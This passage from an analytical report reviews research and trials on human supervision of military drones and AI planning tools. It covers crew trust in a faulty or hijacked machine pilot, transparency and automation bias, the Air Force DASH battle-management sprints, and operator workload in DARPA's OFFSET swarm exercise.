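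The researchers calculated 192 correlations for the third experiment alone. About ten of these would look significant by chance, so they concentrated on the larger ones. For display failures, several of the small correlations went in the opposite direction, with slower teams doing better.

Grimm and colleagues then sorted the teams by how they usually performed on the target where a failure struck and on the next one. They counted 29 teams that did well on both, 19 that did badly on both and nine that did badly and then recovered. No team usually did well on the first and badly on the second. The counts total 57, although only 52 teams took part, perhaps because some teams fit two groups equally well. Most of the teams that did badly when a failure struck also did badly on the next target. For the sergeant, this would mean that one faulty drone could also disrupt the search of the next stretch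 of road.

### Trust after the machine fails

In the third experiment, the crews filled in questionnaires about trust after the fourth and tenth missions. McNeese and colleagues found that trust in the pilot fell over time in strong, average and weak teams, and was lowest in the weak teams. Members of the weak and average teams also trusted their human teammates less.

Low trust may have harmed performance, but it may also have resulted from poor performance. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021), participants saw their scores after every mission, next to the average for other teams, so a team that kept scoring poorly had reason to blame the pilot. In the same study, trust in the pilot was related to recovery from the pilot's own faults but not from display failures, and teams with moderate trust recovered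 best.

*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examined who shared information with whom in the later experiment. After the failures began, the two people volunteered more information to each other and less to the pilot. They also trusted each other more and the pilot less. The pilot followed a script and never volunteered information to them, which may have made it seem a poor partner from the start.

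Withholding messages from the machine pilot makes sense if it has been hijacked, since an enemy may be reading them. But if the pilot has misunderstood an instruction, the crew needs to keep sending the correct information. The crew therefore has to work out what kind of failure it faces before it can know how far to trust the machine.

### Training for failure

The later experiment mainly tested training. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) divided 30 teams into three groups of ten. An experimenter again posed as the pilot. Each team trained for about 70 minutes and then flew five missions, which included display failures, a cut in communications, misunderstandings by the pilot and a hijacking.

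One group received the standard training. The second received coordination training, in which the pilot demonstrated good coordination during a practice mission by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The third received training meant to give them realistic expectations. The researchers told this group that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, made it respond late during practice, and prompted the group to resend their messages.

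The researchers expected coordination training to help with display failures and realistic expectations to help with a faulty pilot. The results were different:

- Coordination training made teams more likely than the standard group to overcome the pilot's failures. They also pushed more information for each request and photographed targets more efficiently. They did no better with display failures.
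- Training in realistic expectations did not improve performance. Trust in the pilot held steady on a single question, while it fell in the other groups, but a longer questionnaire found no significant difference.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training taught crews a routine, but the display and communication failures required them to abandon it. For example, when the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, the photographer had to send them through the navigator. Earlier research with all-human teams found that practising with deliberate disruptions helped in such situations, and Johnson and colleagues propose combining this with the other kinds of training.

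It is unclear whether steady trust was a good result. These crews had just dealt with a pilot that misunderstood them, flew towards the enemy and sent false messages about it. Their trust may have held because they had realistic expectations or because they were too forgiving. Better judgement about the pilot could not have helped them much, because nobody else could fly the aircraft. A sergeant who can take over a drone or send another one would benefit more from judging accurately which drone to trust.

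The benefit of coordination training may not extend to hijackings, because the analysis grouped the hijacking with two kinds of misunderstanding. A crew can resolve a misunderstanding by communicating more with the pilot, but this does not work when an enemy controls the replies. A later study of strong, average and weak crews found that requests for information were particularly important during failures, so an army that trained crews only to send information without being asked could neglect a useful skill.

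These papers on adaptation, trust and training reuse the same two sets of teams, 22 in one experiment and 30 in the other, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments would be.

### If the pilot were a language model

The ACT-R program's limited vocabulary shaped all of this later research, because the experimenters who posed as the pilot imitated the program. Crews kept a sheet of example messages beside them so that the pilot would understand what they typed. Language models can handle ordinary, badly typed sentences, and a designer can instruct them to send information before anyone asks. With a language model as the pilot, some of the misunderstandings in the simulator would then disappear, and the crew might send more information unasked in return.

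A hijacking could become harder to detect with a language model, because the model could generate reasons for the detour instead of following a script. More communication with the pilot would then give the enemy more chances to persuade the crew.

In the simulator, the navigator could still see that the aircraft was off its route. A better test would give each crew several hijackings mixed with harmless detours, count both false alarms and misses, and vary whether the crew had an independent view of the aircraft.

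## Trials of plans proposed by software and reviewed by people

The crews in Arizona had to judge a machine pilot that was already flying the aircraft. Planning software lets people object earlier, because it waits for the operator to accept or reject its plan. It might propose to the sergeant that four drones follow the road while two fly over the ridge, and offer an alternative. The review is useful only if the sergeant rejects bad plans more often than good ones. Laboratory studies have measured how well people do this, and since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing planning software with its own staff.

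### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of each block's missions. Anyone who always accepted it would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions, or 63%.

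The blocks differed in how much the software revealed. The researchers followed a model of transparency with three levels, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out. For the sergeant's drones, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the software shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | Four drones follow the road and two cross the ridge |
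| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The ridge route avoids a known jammer |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, the chance of success and what it is unsure of | The two drones should arrive in six minutes, but wind may delay them |

Participants saw level 1 in one block, levels 1 and 2 in another, and all three levels in a third. They were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels. They also trusted the software more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response time did not increase, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

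The software in this experiment was wrong because it had not taken account of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. An explanation helps in that situation because it lets the operator see what is missing. The 2018 review gives the example of a plan based on three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. Without the explanation, the operator might never realise that this constraint had made the plan worse. But if the sergeant and the software relied on the same spoofed map, the explanation would be wrong even if it was consistent and detailed.

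### Later experiments, including some that disagree

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned display that treated uncertainty as a separate item. Participants again made the best decisions when they had the most information, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer. According to the review, they may have spent the extra time reading. A sergeant who has half a minute to approve a plan may not have that extra time.

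Displaying a machine's uncertainty does not always help. In another experiment in the review, people watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot mule that carried supplies for a squad. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when it displayed its expectations. Also displaying its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

In the RoboLeader experiments, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with the help of software that recommended route changes. Some received only the recommendation, some also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some received the reason and the time of the report it was based on. The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Participants who were also given the time did about as badly as those given no reason, and they reported more trust in the software than those given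 the reason alone.

The researchers think the time of a report was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened since. But an operator needs to know a report's age when jamming delays messages, so a designer can't leave it out. A display could show what the time implies instead, for example by marking the fog as unconfirmed.

In another RoboLeader experiment, where participants had information about both routes, explanations did little to help anyone and hurt the performance of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Participants may have needed the explanations less because they could compare the routes themselves.

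*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a larger test in which 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles for a mission, with up to 25 seconds for each choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and adjust for conditions such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. When the software showed how it had made its calculations and the outcomes it predicted, the students used its advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

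In the same experiment, half the participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This label did not improve their results overall. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the bad recommendations, but they also rejected more of the good ones and took longer. Similarly, in an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, those who could see the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected every low-confidence recommendation, including correct ones. The sergeant who sees "low confidence" beside the farm trailers therefore has good reason to look again before concluding that the label "truck" is wrong.

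### Does review catch bad plans when time is short?

To measure automation bias, researchers need both the share of good recommendations that people accept and the share of bad ones that they reject, because overall accuracy can hide the bias. Suppose software is right 75% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its good plans and rejects 60% of its bad ones. The reviewer makes the right decision in 82.5% of cases. If an explanation then leads the reviewer to accept 97% of the good plans, accuracy rises to almost 88%, even though the reviewer still rejects only 60% of the bad ones.

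*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result from two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Greater transparency helped people tell good advice from bad, but most of the benefit came from accepting more of the good advice, and people became more inclined to agree. In a study by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), greater transparency led people to reject fewer bad recommendations and made them poorer judges overall. In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people reject bad advice from software they knew to be less reliable, but it did not stop them from accepting the occasional mistake from software they knew to be very reliable.

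People therefore review a military tool's output least carefully once the tool has earned their trust. Such over-trust has also contributed to real accidents. People can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

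None of these experiments shows what happens as people get less time to decide. The students with 25 seconds per choice all had the same limit, so their results show that explanations can help under moderate time pressure, but not how quickly that help disappears as the limit gets shorter. It probably does disappear, because people need time to compare an explanation with what they know, but can accept the first plan on the list almost immediately.

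### The Air Force planning sprints

The US Air Force calls its trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They are unrelated to the DASH simulation of bait tasks. In each sprint, software companies and a team of Air Force programmers build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from consoles, test them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. Each of the 2025 sprints covered one small part of the battle managers' work. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's officers and press office.

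| Trial | Task | People without the software | With the software, or the software alone | Quality of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors about as common as people's |
| July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Errors about as common as people's; about 70% of one tool's output valid |
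| September 2025 | Write whole courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
| May 2026 | Identify objects, match resources and write courses of action | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figure given |
| July 2026 | Recommend actions and write courses of action | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

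The April 2025 sprint came closest to testing a team. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with the new software. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But the session without software always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

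The speed-up in the July 2025 sprint depends on the measure used. The software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. The software therefore cut the wait by a factor of 120 and the time per plan by a factor of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at sixteen-fold. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the whole process took about ten minutes without the tools.

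Reviewing the plans takes longer than producing them. If a battle manager spent 25 seconds on each of the ten plans, as the students could in the laboratory, the review would take just over four minutes. The team would then still be much faster than people working alone, but less than four times as fast. Most of the team's time would go to the review, so a commander in a hurry would be tempted to shorten it.

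The plans also needed human review. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the sprint, said not all of the machine plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle. Claude described to The War Zone a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor, which needs a clear view of its target, in cloudy weather. The weapon, the aircraft and the target could all be right, so a reviewer who checked only those would approve the plan.

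Official statements were more positive, describing the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts can be true, because people also produce many plans that wouldn't work. U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* adds that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If a single flaw caused a fifth of the recommendations to fail, the tool's errors were not random. Reviewers could have caught most of them by learning to spot that flaw, but would otherwise have missed the same mistake repeatedly.

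Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or at least one every 0.6 seconds, so nobody could have read them all. The software ranked its suggestions, and in practice people choose from the top of such a list. The ranking therefore largely determines which plans they consider, and they would probably never see a good plan ranked 200th.

### People at 48%, the best tool at 97%

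In the September 2025 sprint, battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took about 19 minutes to write courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its options met the same standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their training and put them under stress. Most had experience of air operations, but some problems involved ships, satellites or electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had cleaned up every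 spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for service, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical people. It would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, and an army that bought the second-best tool would want to know that tool's score. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and both sides had received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure.

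The two percentages describe people alone and software alone. They do not show how good the plans were after people had reviewed the software's suggestions. One battle manager, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. To see what review might add, take a reviewer who accepts 90% of workable plans and rejects 60% of unworkable ones, and give that person 100 plans from a tool at each of two levels of quality:

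| | Tool with 70% workable plans | Tool with 97% workable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plans rejected | 18 | about 2 |
| Workable plans rejected by mistake | 7 | about 10 |
| Unworkable share before review | 30% | 3% |
| Unworkable share of accepted plans | 16% | about 1.4% |

Review roughly halves the share of bad plans in both cases. With the better tool, however, the reviewer rejects about five good plans for every bad one. That may be acceptable if a bad plan could kill civilians, but not if the delay endangers the convoy. Reviewers are more useful when they have information that the software lacks, as Mercado's students did.

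### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools built by different companies. One identified objects, another matched each object with forces that could deal with it, and a third wrote courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from each tool to the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a crew could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

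Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If three tools were each right 97% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right in 91% of cases, or 73% if each were right 90% of the time. A person who reviews only the final plan may not notice that the software mistook a fishing boat for a patrol boat at the start, because the later steps follow logically from that mistake. An operator needs to be able to check the identification on which the plan is based.

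Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes how the July 2026 sprint made the scenario harder by changing the rules of engagement (which set out when forces may attack) while crews were working. This is a valuable test because a plan can become forbidden even when nothing on the battlefield has changed. The account gives no figures for how quickly the people or the software adjusted.

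### From a sentence to a checked command

Battle managers choose among finished plans, but the sergeant may prefer to say what the drones should do. A language model can turn the words into a task, as UAV-SwarmAgent does when it writes code from a typed request. Suppose the sergeant says, "Check the road as far as the farm, stay high and keep away from the village." A careful system would handle this in five steps:

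1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A language model fills in a form with the name of the play, the stretch of road, the minimum height and the area to avoid.
3. Ordinary software checks the form against the map, the batteries, the height limits and any forbidden zones.
4. The screen shows the route and the limits, and the sergeant confirms or corrects them.
5. The drones divide up the road and set off.

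The automatic check should reject an impossible command from the language model, such as a height below the treetops, but it will pass a possible command that the sergeant did not intend. For example, if there are two farms on the road, a route to the wrong one will pass. Similarly, "high" could mean 60 metres or 300. Only the sergeant can catch these errors, and only if the screen shows the model's interpretation instead of repeating the sergeant's sentence.

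Small error rates add up here too. The example command has at least five parts that the software must get right: the task, the road, the farm, the height and the village. If it got each part right 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right about 90% of the time.

The Air Force sprints offer some evidence of how military language causes trouble, but no error rate for spoken commands. Captain Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop that in July 2025 the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. Battle managers sat beside the programmers and taught them the job's vocabulary. In September the organisers watched for hallucinations, or false outputs that a language model presents as fact, and saw none. According to Henley, however, Ohlund warned that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. The winning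 company's preparation of the written guidance also suggests that much of the interpretation happened before timing began, whereas a sergeant's spoken order would come without that preparation.

The harm a misunderstanding does depends on how soon someone notices it. If the drones fly at 15 metres per second to a farm two kilometres too far away, they lose about four and a half minutes on the round trip. A ten-second confirmation that caught every such mistake would save time overall if the software misunderstood more than about one command in 27. When a mistake could send a drone over an air defence unit or lead to an attack on the wrong building, confirmation is worthwhile even if errors are very rare.

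Jamming makes a wrong command even more harmful. With a working link, the sergeant can see the drones pass the right farm and call them back. If the link fails just after they set off, they will carry out the wrong command to the end. The sergeant should therefore take the most care over commands that will be hardest to withdraw.

Talking to the software can also help people review its plans. The 2018 transparency review described IMPACT, an American project in which an operator calls up plays for mixed groups of vehicles, changes a plan's constraints and asks for the reasons behind it. According to the review, adding a chat box to a simplified laboratory version would require either extensive training for the person or software with a robust grasp of ordinary language. Language models now provide much of that grasp. The sergeant could ask why two drones are crossing the ridge, mention that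 the jammer moved last night and get a new plan in seconds.

### Can machines respond to something new?

The September 2025 sprint, whose results came out in January 2026, was a fairly direct test of the novelty premise, the claim that machines cannot respond creatively to the unforeseen. It gave people and software the same unfamiliar problems, including investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The best software produced workable plans about twice as often as the people did.

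The argument for keeping people in the team is that they can handle problems nobody trained for. If they do badly as soon as a problem is unfamiliar, that counts against the argument, so the result matters even though the problems were outside their training.

The novelty premise is false as a general claim about planning. Training can narrow the options people consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the July 2025 sprint, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software that considers every available resource can propose combinations that a specialist would overlook.

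A narrower version may still hold. The problem in the September sprint was new, but the software had a briefing that described the forces, their weapons and the chances of success, so most of the facts needed to solve it were available. The trials tested the ability to make a new plan from known facts much more thoroughly than the ability to recognise that the facts have changed.

The simulation could not fully include weather, for example, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, telling participants that an airfield had closed or that a flight was late. Participants did not have to work out from a few odd reports that a storm was coming. The error with the infrared weapon in the earlier sprint came from failing to work out the weather's effects, since the tool could match weapons to targets but did not account for the clouds. Mercado's software also made its mistakes by ignoring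 outside information.

In these cases people can be useful without being more creative than the software, as long as they know something relevant and realise that it matters. This advantage is weaker than the novelty premise suggests, because engineers can remove part of it by connecting the software to weather reports and intelligence. It is also more durable in one respect, because a person may hear something that the software has no other way to get. If a villager tells the sergeant that families have been sheltering in farm trailers, that villager may be the only source, and the software cannot use the information until somebody passes it on.

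Results from planning software in an office also do not transfer directly to a drone whose link has been cut. A large language model runs on powerful computers, usually in a data centre. A small drone has to carry its own computer and battery, so it can run only much smaller programs, and flying, avoiding obstacles and recognising objects may take up most of its computing capacity. When jamming cuts the drone off from the sergeant, the drone also loses any help from the larger model. Jamming can also cut the sergeant's truck off from the data centre.

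Planning ahead can make up for some of this. Ohlund described the software's strength as exploring many courses of action, which keeps other options open when forces carry out only a few. Before the drones leave, a large model could prepare responses to dozens of possible events, such as a roadblock, a decoy or a group of civilians on the road, and load them on board. Beyond the bend, the drone would then only need a way to choose the response that fits, rather than devise one.

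The trailers make that decision difficult because the blankets hide what is underneath. A prepared plan for civilians is useless if the drone does not recognise that civilians may be present. Designers can give the drone a cautious default, such as keeping its distance, taking more pictures and returning to where the link last worked. An enemy who learned that default could keep the drones busy by hanging blankets over empty trailers all along the valley.

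## Field exercises with large groups of vehicles

In exercises with real vehicles, drones can run out of battery, hit power lines or get in each other's way at take-off, none of which could happen in the Air Force's simulated combat. The best-documented exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, at the end of a DARPA programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six field experiments of increasing difficulty since 2017. The programme's goal was for infantry units to use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities, according to *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021).

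The base has a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, brought their own vehicles and software. Only the Raytheon team published measurements of its operators' workload, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). Its groups included up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots and 125 simulated vehicles during the exercise, though it may not have reached these maximums in the same mission. The real vehicles were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each. One person at a time usually directed all the vehicles in virtual reality.

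### One command, step by step

The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles and wore a headset that showed the town as a model on a table. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who led the workload research, compares the job to a quarterback's because the operator selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

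To search the outside of a building, the operator points a hand controller at it in the model, opens a menu and chooses "surveil". The operator can pick particular vehicles or a named group, or let a central dispatcher choose. The dispatcher looks for suitably equipped vehicles near the building. The surveil play requires a set number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera, but the aircraft can be any model.

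Each aircraft plans its own route, climbs above the roofs and trees, flies to the building and descends to examine the walls. If another vehicle blocks its way, it tries to solve the problem itself. If it stays stuck, the operator can send a "nudge", which makes it climb a little and plan a new route.

The aircraft look for printed tags, similar to QR codes, that stand for enemy fighters, civilians, bombs or pieces of intelligence. Software reads a tag's number and looks up its meaning in a table. An icon then appears on the operator's model of the town. If the tag stands for an enemy, a ring around the icon shows how close a vehicle can safely go.

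An aircraft's battery lasts only 10 to 20 minutes in the air, so a search can easily take longer than one aircraft can fly. When a battery runs low, the software can send another aircraft to continue the task without waiting for the operator. The first aircraft flies back to the launch area, where a person changes its battery.

Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the operator started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The plan that opened the mission on 16 November contained eight plays, each for several vehicles. The operator had no practical way to change a plan from inside the headset, so they had to create new plays by hand to respond to a new threat.

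### How hard the operators worked

Adams and colleagues had the operators wear a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined the readings into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The researchers also asked the operators to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

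Two people took turns as operator. The team completed 20 shifts, and the researchers collected data in 12 of them. Rain forced the team to hold four of those 12 in a hotel conference room, with only simulated vehicles.

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2% because it divides by the 11,804 normal scores instead of the total.) The overload came in many short spells spread over eight of the twelve shifts, which is consistent with the abstract's statement that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

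The operator's workload was uneven, which the average does not show. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched. During the visit, 16% of the operator's scores were in the overload range, compared with 5% after most of the visitors had left.

The table shows half of the measured shifts.

| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in overload | Operator's own rating of workload (out of 100) |
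|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m., hotel | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 14 November | About 90 real and up to 118 simulated | 0.5% | 37 |
| 16 November | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17 November, midday | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% | 33 |
| 17 November, afternoon | 31 real | 0% | 27 |
| 18 November, afternoon (two operators, one measured) | 140 real, later also 50 simulated | 0% | 38 |

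Overload did not depend only on the number of vehicles. The longest period of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came at midday on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing. The operator was trying to get commands through to 30 simulated vehicles while the real ones were on the ground.

The highest score came on 16 November, seven minutes into the mission, when the operator was trying to work out which aircraft were still stuck above the launch area and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or the simulated enemy had disabled them. The longest overload that day also came while the operator was counting the vehicles that were still active and those that needed new batteries. These questions would be much harder to answer if an opponent cut some of the links.

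Choosing vehicles one at a time was another heavy burden, and a group command no longer saves effort when the operator has to check every vehicle. In some shifts, real and simulated aircraft were available together, and the dispatcher would assign either kind. One operator had to pick out only simulated aircraft from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one and endanger the safety staff. The operator reported feeling "red lined" whenever they could not trust the dispatcher's choices.

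### Weaknesses in the workload scores

The researchers did not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average value from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft. One of the two operators considered visual work the largest part of the job, at 35% of the total. Because the value was fixed, the score could not rise when the display filled with vehicles, and the true share of overload may have been higher.

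The noise meter worked for only about a fifth of the readings in five of the twelve shifts, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values in a realistic range. They also had to use a modelled value for speech in six shifts.

Stress caused errors in the opposite direction because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm partly counted as physical effort. On the day of the visit, some of the operator's scores for physical work reached the overload range even though the operator had not moved enough to explain them.

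The shift in the hotel casts the most doubt on the scores. It had the highest average score and the largest share of overload, but its operator rated it the easiest of the twelve. The operator may have been a poor judge, or the algorithm may have misread the data. Either way, the figure of 3.1% is a rough estimate. The operators' own ratings, which averaged 33 out of 100, are better evidence that they could usually manage the work, though people who helped build a system may rate it favorably.

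### Did one person supervise 100 robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" On the measured shifts, however, no operator working alone had 100 real vehicles in action. On 16 November, the operator deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the whole shift reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated vehicles, and those 103 were not necessarily all active at once. The team planned to deploy 118 real vehicles the next day, but network failures kept almost all of them on the ground for the first hour and a half, and the team then continued with 81. On 18 November, it had 140 real vehicles ready, but two operators shared them.

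News reports gave higher figures. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator had used Raytheon's system to control 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. None of the measured shifts matches this. It may refer to one of the other shifts, in which case the operator's workload is unknown.

The operators were also far from typical. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week and played video games for about as many hours. An infantry unit could train specialists to a similar standard, but the study does not show how long the training would take or how many soldiers could reach that standard.

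The operator also had a lot of help. Other people laid out the vehicles, changed batteries and watched for safety hazards, and a team member told the operator which plays to use. Both operators said these conversations added to their workload, because they had to turn their attention away from the virtual town and back.

Some of the help given during the exercise would be impossible in a war. The simulated enemy could disable vehicles through a short-range Bluetooth signal, and on 16 November it disabled so many that the number of active vehicles fell steeply. Disabled aircraft flew home and landed, and a person with a Bluetooth device then walked through the launch area and reactivated them so that they could fly again. Real losses would have left the operator with a much smaller group to supervise for the rest of the shift.

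The enemy was also easy to recognise, because software could look up the number on each tag. The sergeant's farm trailers have no such number. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the operator's workload. The operator might not have been able to look at the trailers on video either. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them and vehicles often lost contact. Without video, an operator cannot catch deceived drones by comparing the picture with the map, as the Duke participants did.

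The system's designers assumed that the operator would have fast, reliable links to the vehicles. But the network failed repeatedly without any enemy interference. At one point, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and the team went on sending commands. "We were flying blind," one operator said. On 17 November, in gusty wind, some of the older aircraft began crashing soon after launch. The display was not showing where the vehicles were, so the operator could not order the other vehicles home for several minutes.

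The exercise showed that a highly trained operator can launch a large group and redirect it with plays for up to three and a half hours, as long as the links work and the software recognises what it finds. The fan-out formula would have predicted such large groups only if the vehicles needed almost no individual help. But the study measured workload rather than how well the missions went, so it cannot show whether one operator with 90 vehicles achieved more than two operators with 45 each.

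### Northrop Grumman's account of the same exercise

The other team reported a larger group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one operator controlling 174 real vehicles at once, out of 274 that Northrop Grumman had brought. Before the exercise, the defence publisher Janes reported that both teams would attempt more than 200.

Northrop Grumman's operator used a laptop and a mouse, drawing a circle on the map to order an aerial search or an arrow to send a vehicle along a route. In one mission, the operator deployed every available vehicle with nine plays and 14 drawn areas, points and lines. In a mission with 100 vehicles, the organisers' software recorded about 600 different tags found in the first 20 minutes.

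The company that made the system concludes that one soldier might in future control more than 150 vehicles instead of one. Its own staff filled all the main roles, and it reported no measurements of their workload. It planned to do a proper user study later.

The "single operator" also worked with 12 or 13 other people. A commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer monitored the vehicles' condition, and an officer directed the work in the field. Another eight or nine people handled deployment and safety, and a specialist looked after the network. The whole team therefore had about 13 vehicles per person. That is still far fewer people than one pilot per drone would require, but an army deciding how many soldiers to assign would have to use this ratio rather than 174 vehicles per person.

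The robots' abilities limited the team more than the operator's attention did. Ground robots could not locate themselves precisely enough to drive through a doorway, so the team mostly took part in reconnaissance rather than the later assaults. When a robot failed at a task, others had to take over or the commander had to change the plan. At times, the robots stood idle because the operator had no useful work to give them. Trees were missing from the digital map, so the operator had to mark them as no-go areas by hand.

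The display's map might help people account for outdated information. It showed areas that a vehicle had just seen in full colour, then gradually turned them magenta over 20 minutes. People in the RoboLeader experiments had struggled to use the time of a report, and a colour may be easier to interpret. However, the company did not test whether the colours led to better decisions.

Both teams also relied on central software to assign the work. The operator could not command the swarm if Northrop Grumman's program failed, or an individual vehicle if the program lost contact with it. The company planned to run copies of the program on the vehicles.

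### Congestion and a second operator

Larger groups also caused congestion. DARPA wanted to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, but the aircraft needed extra space between them because of satellite positioning errors. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) explains that the launch area grew with each exercise, but the space per vehicle did not necessarily grow much. The Raytheon team usually reduced crowding by launching vehicles for different parts of the town separately. When it launched everything at once for the visitors, many vehicles blocked one another, and trying to free them increased the operator's workload.

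On 18 November, the two teams operated together in what DARPA hoped would be the largest swarm ever, with 321 real vehicles ready between them. Each team took half of the town and could see where the other's vehicles were. However, the teams did not communicate directly, and no software divided the work among all the vehicles, so they operated as two separate swarms.

The Raytheon team used both of its operators that afternoon, one for the west side of its area and one for the east. One operator said the split lowered the workload because a trusted colleague was looking after the other side. The second said it raised the workload because they had to talk more and work out whose command had caused something near the boundary. The researchers had data only for the operator who found it easier. Network failures also stopped much of the activity, so the shift was a poor test of sharing a swarm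 between operators.

### Trials with real electronic attacks

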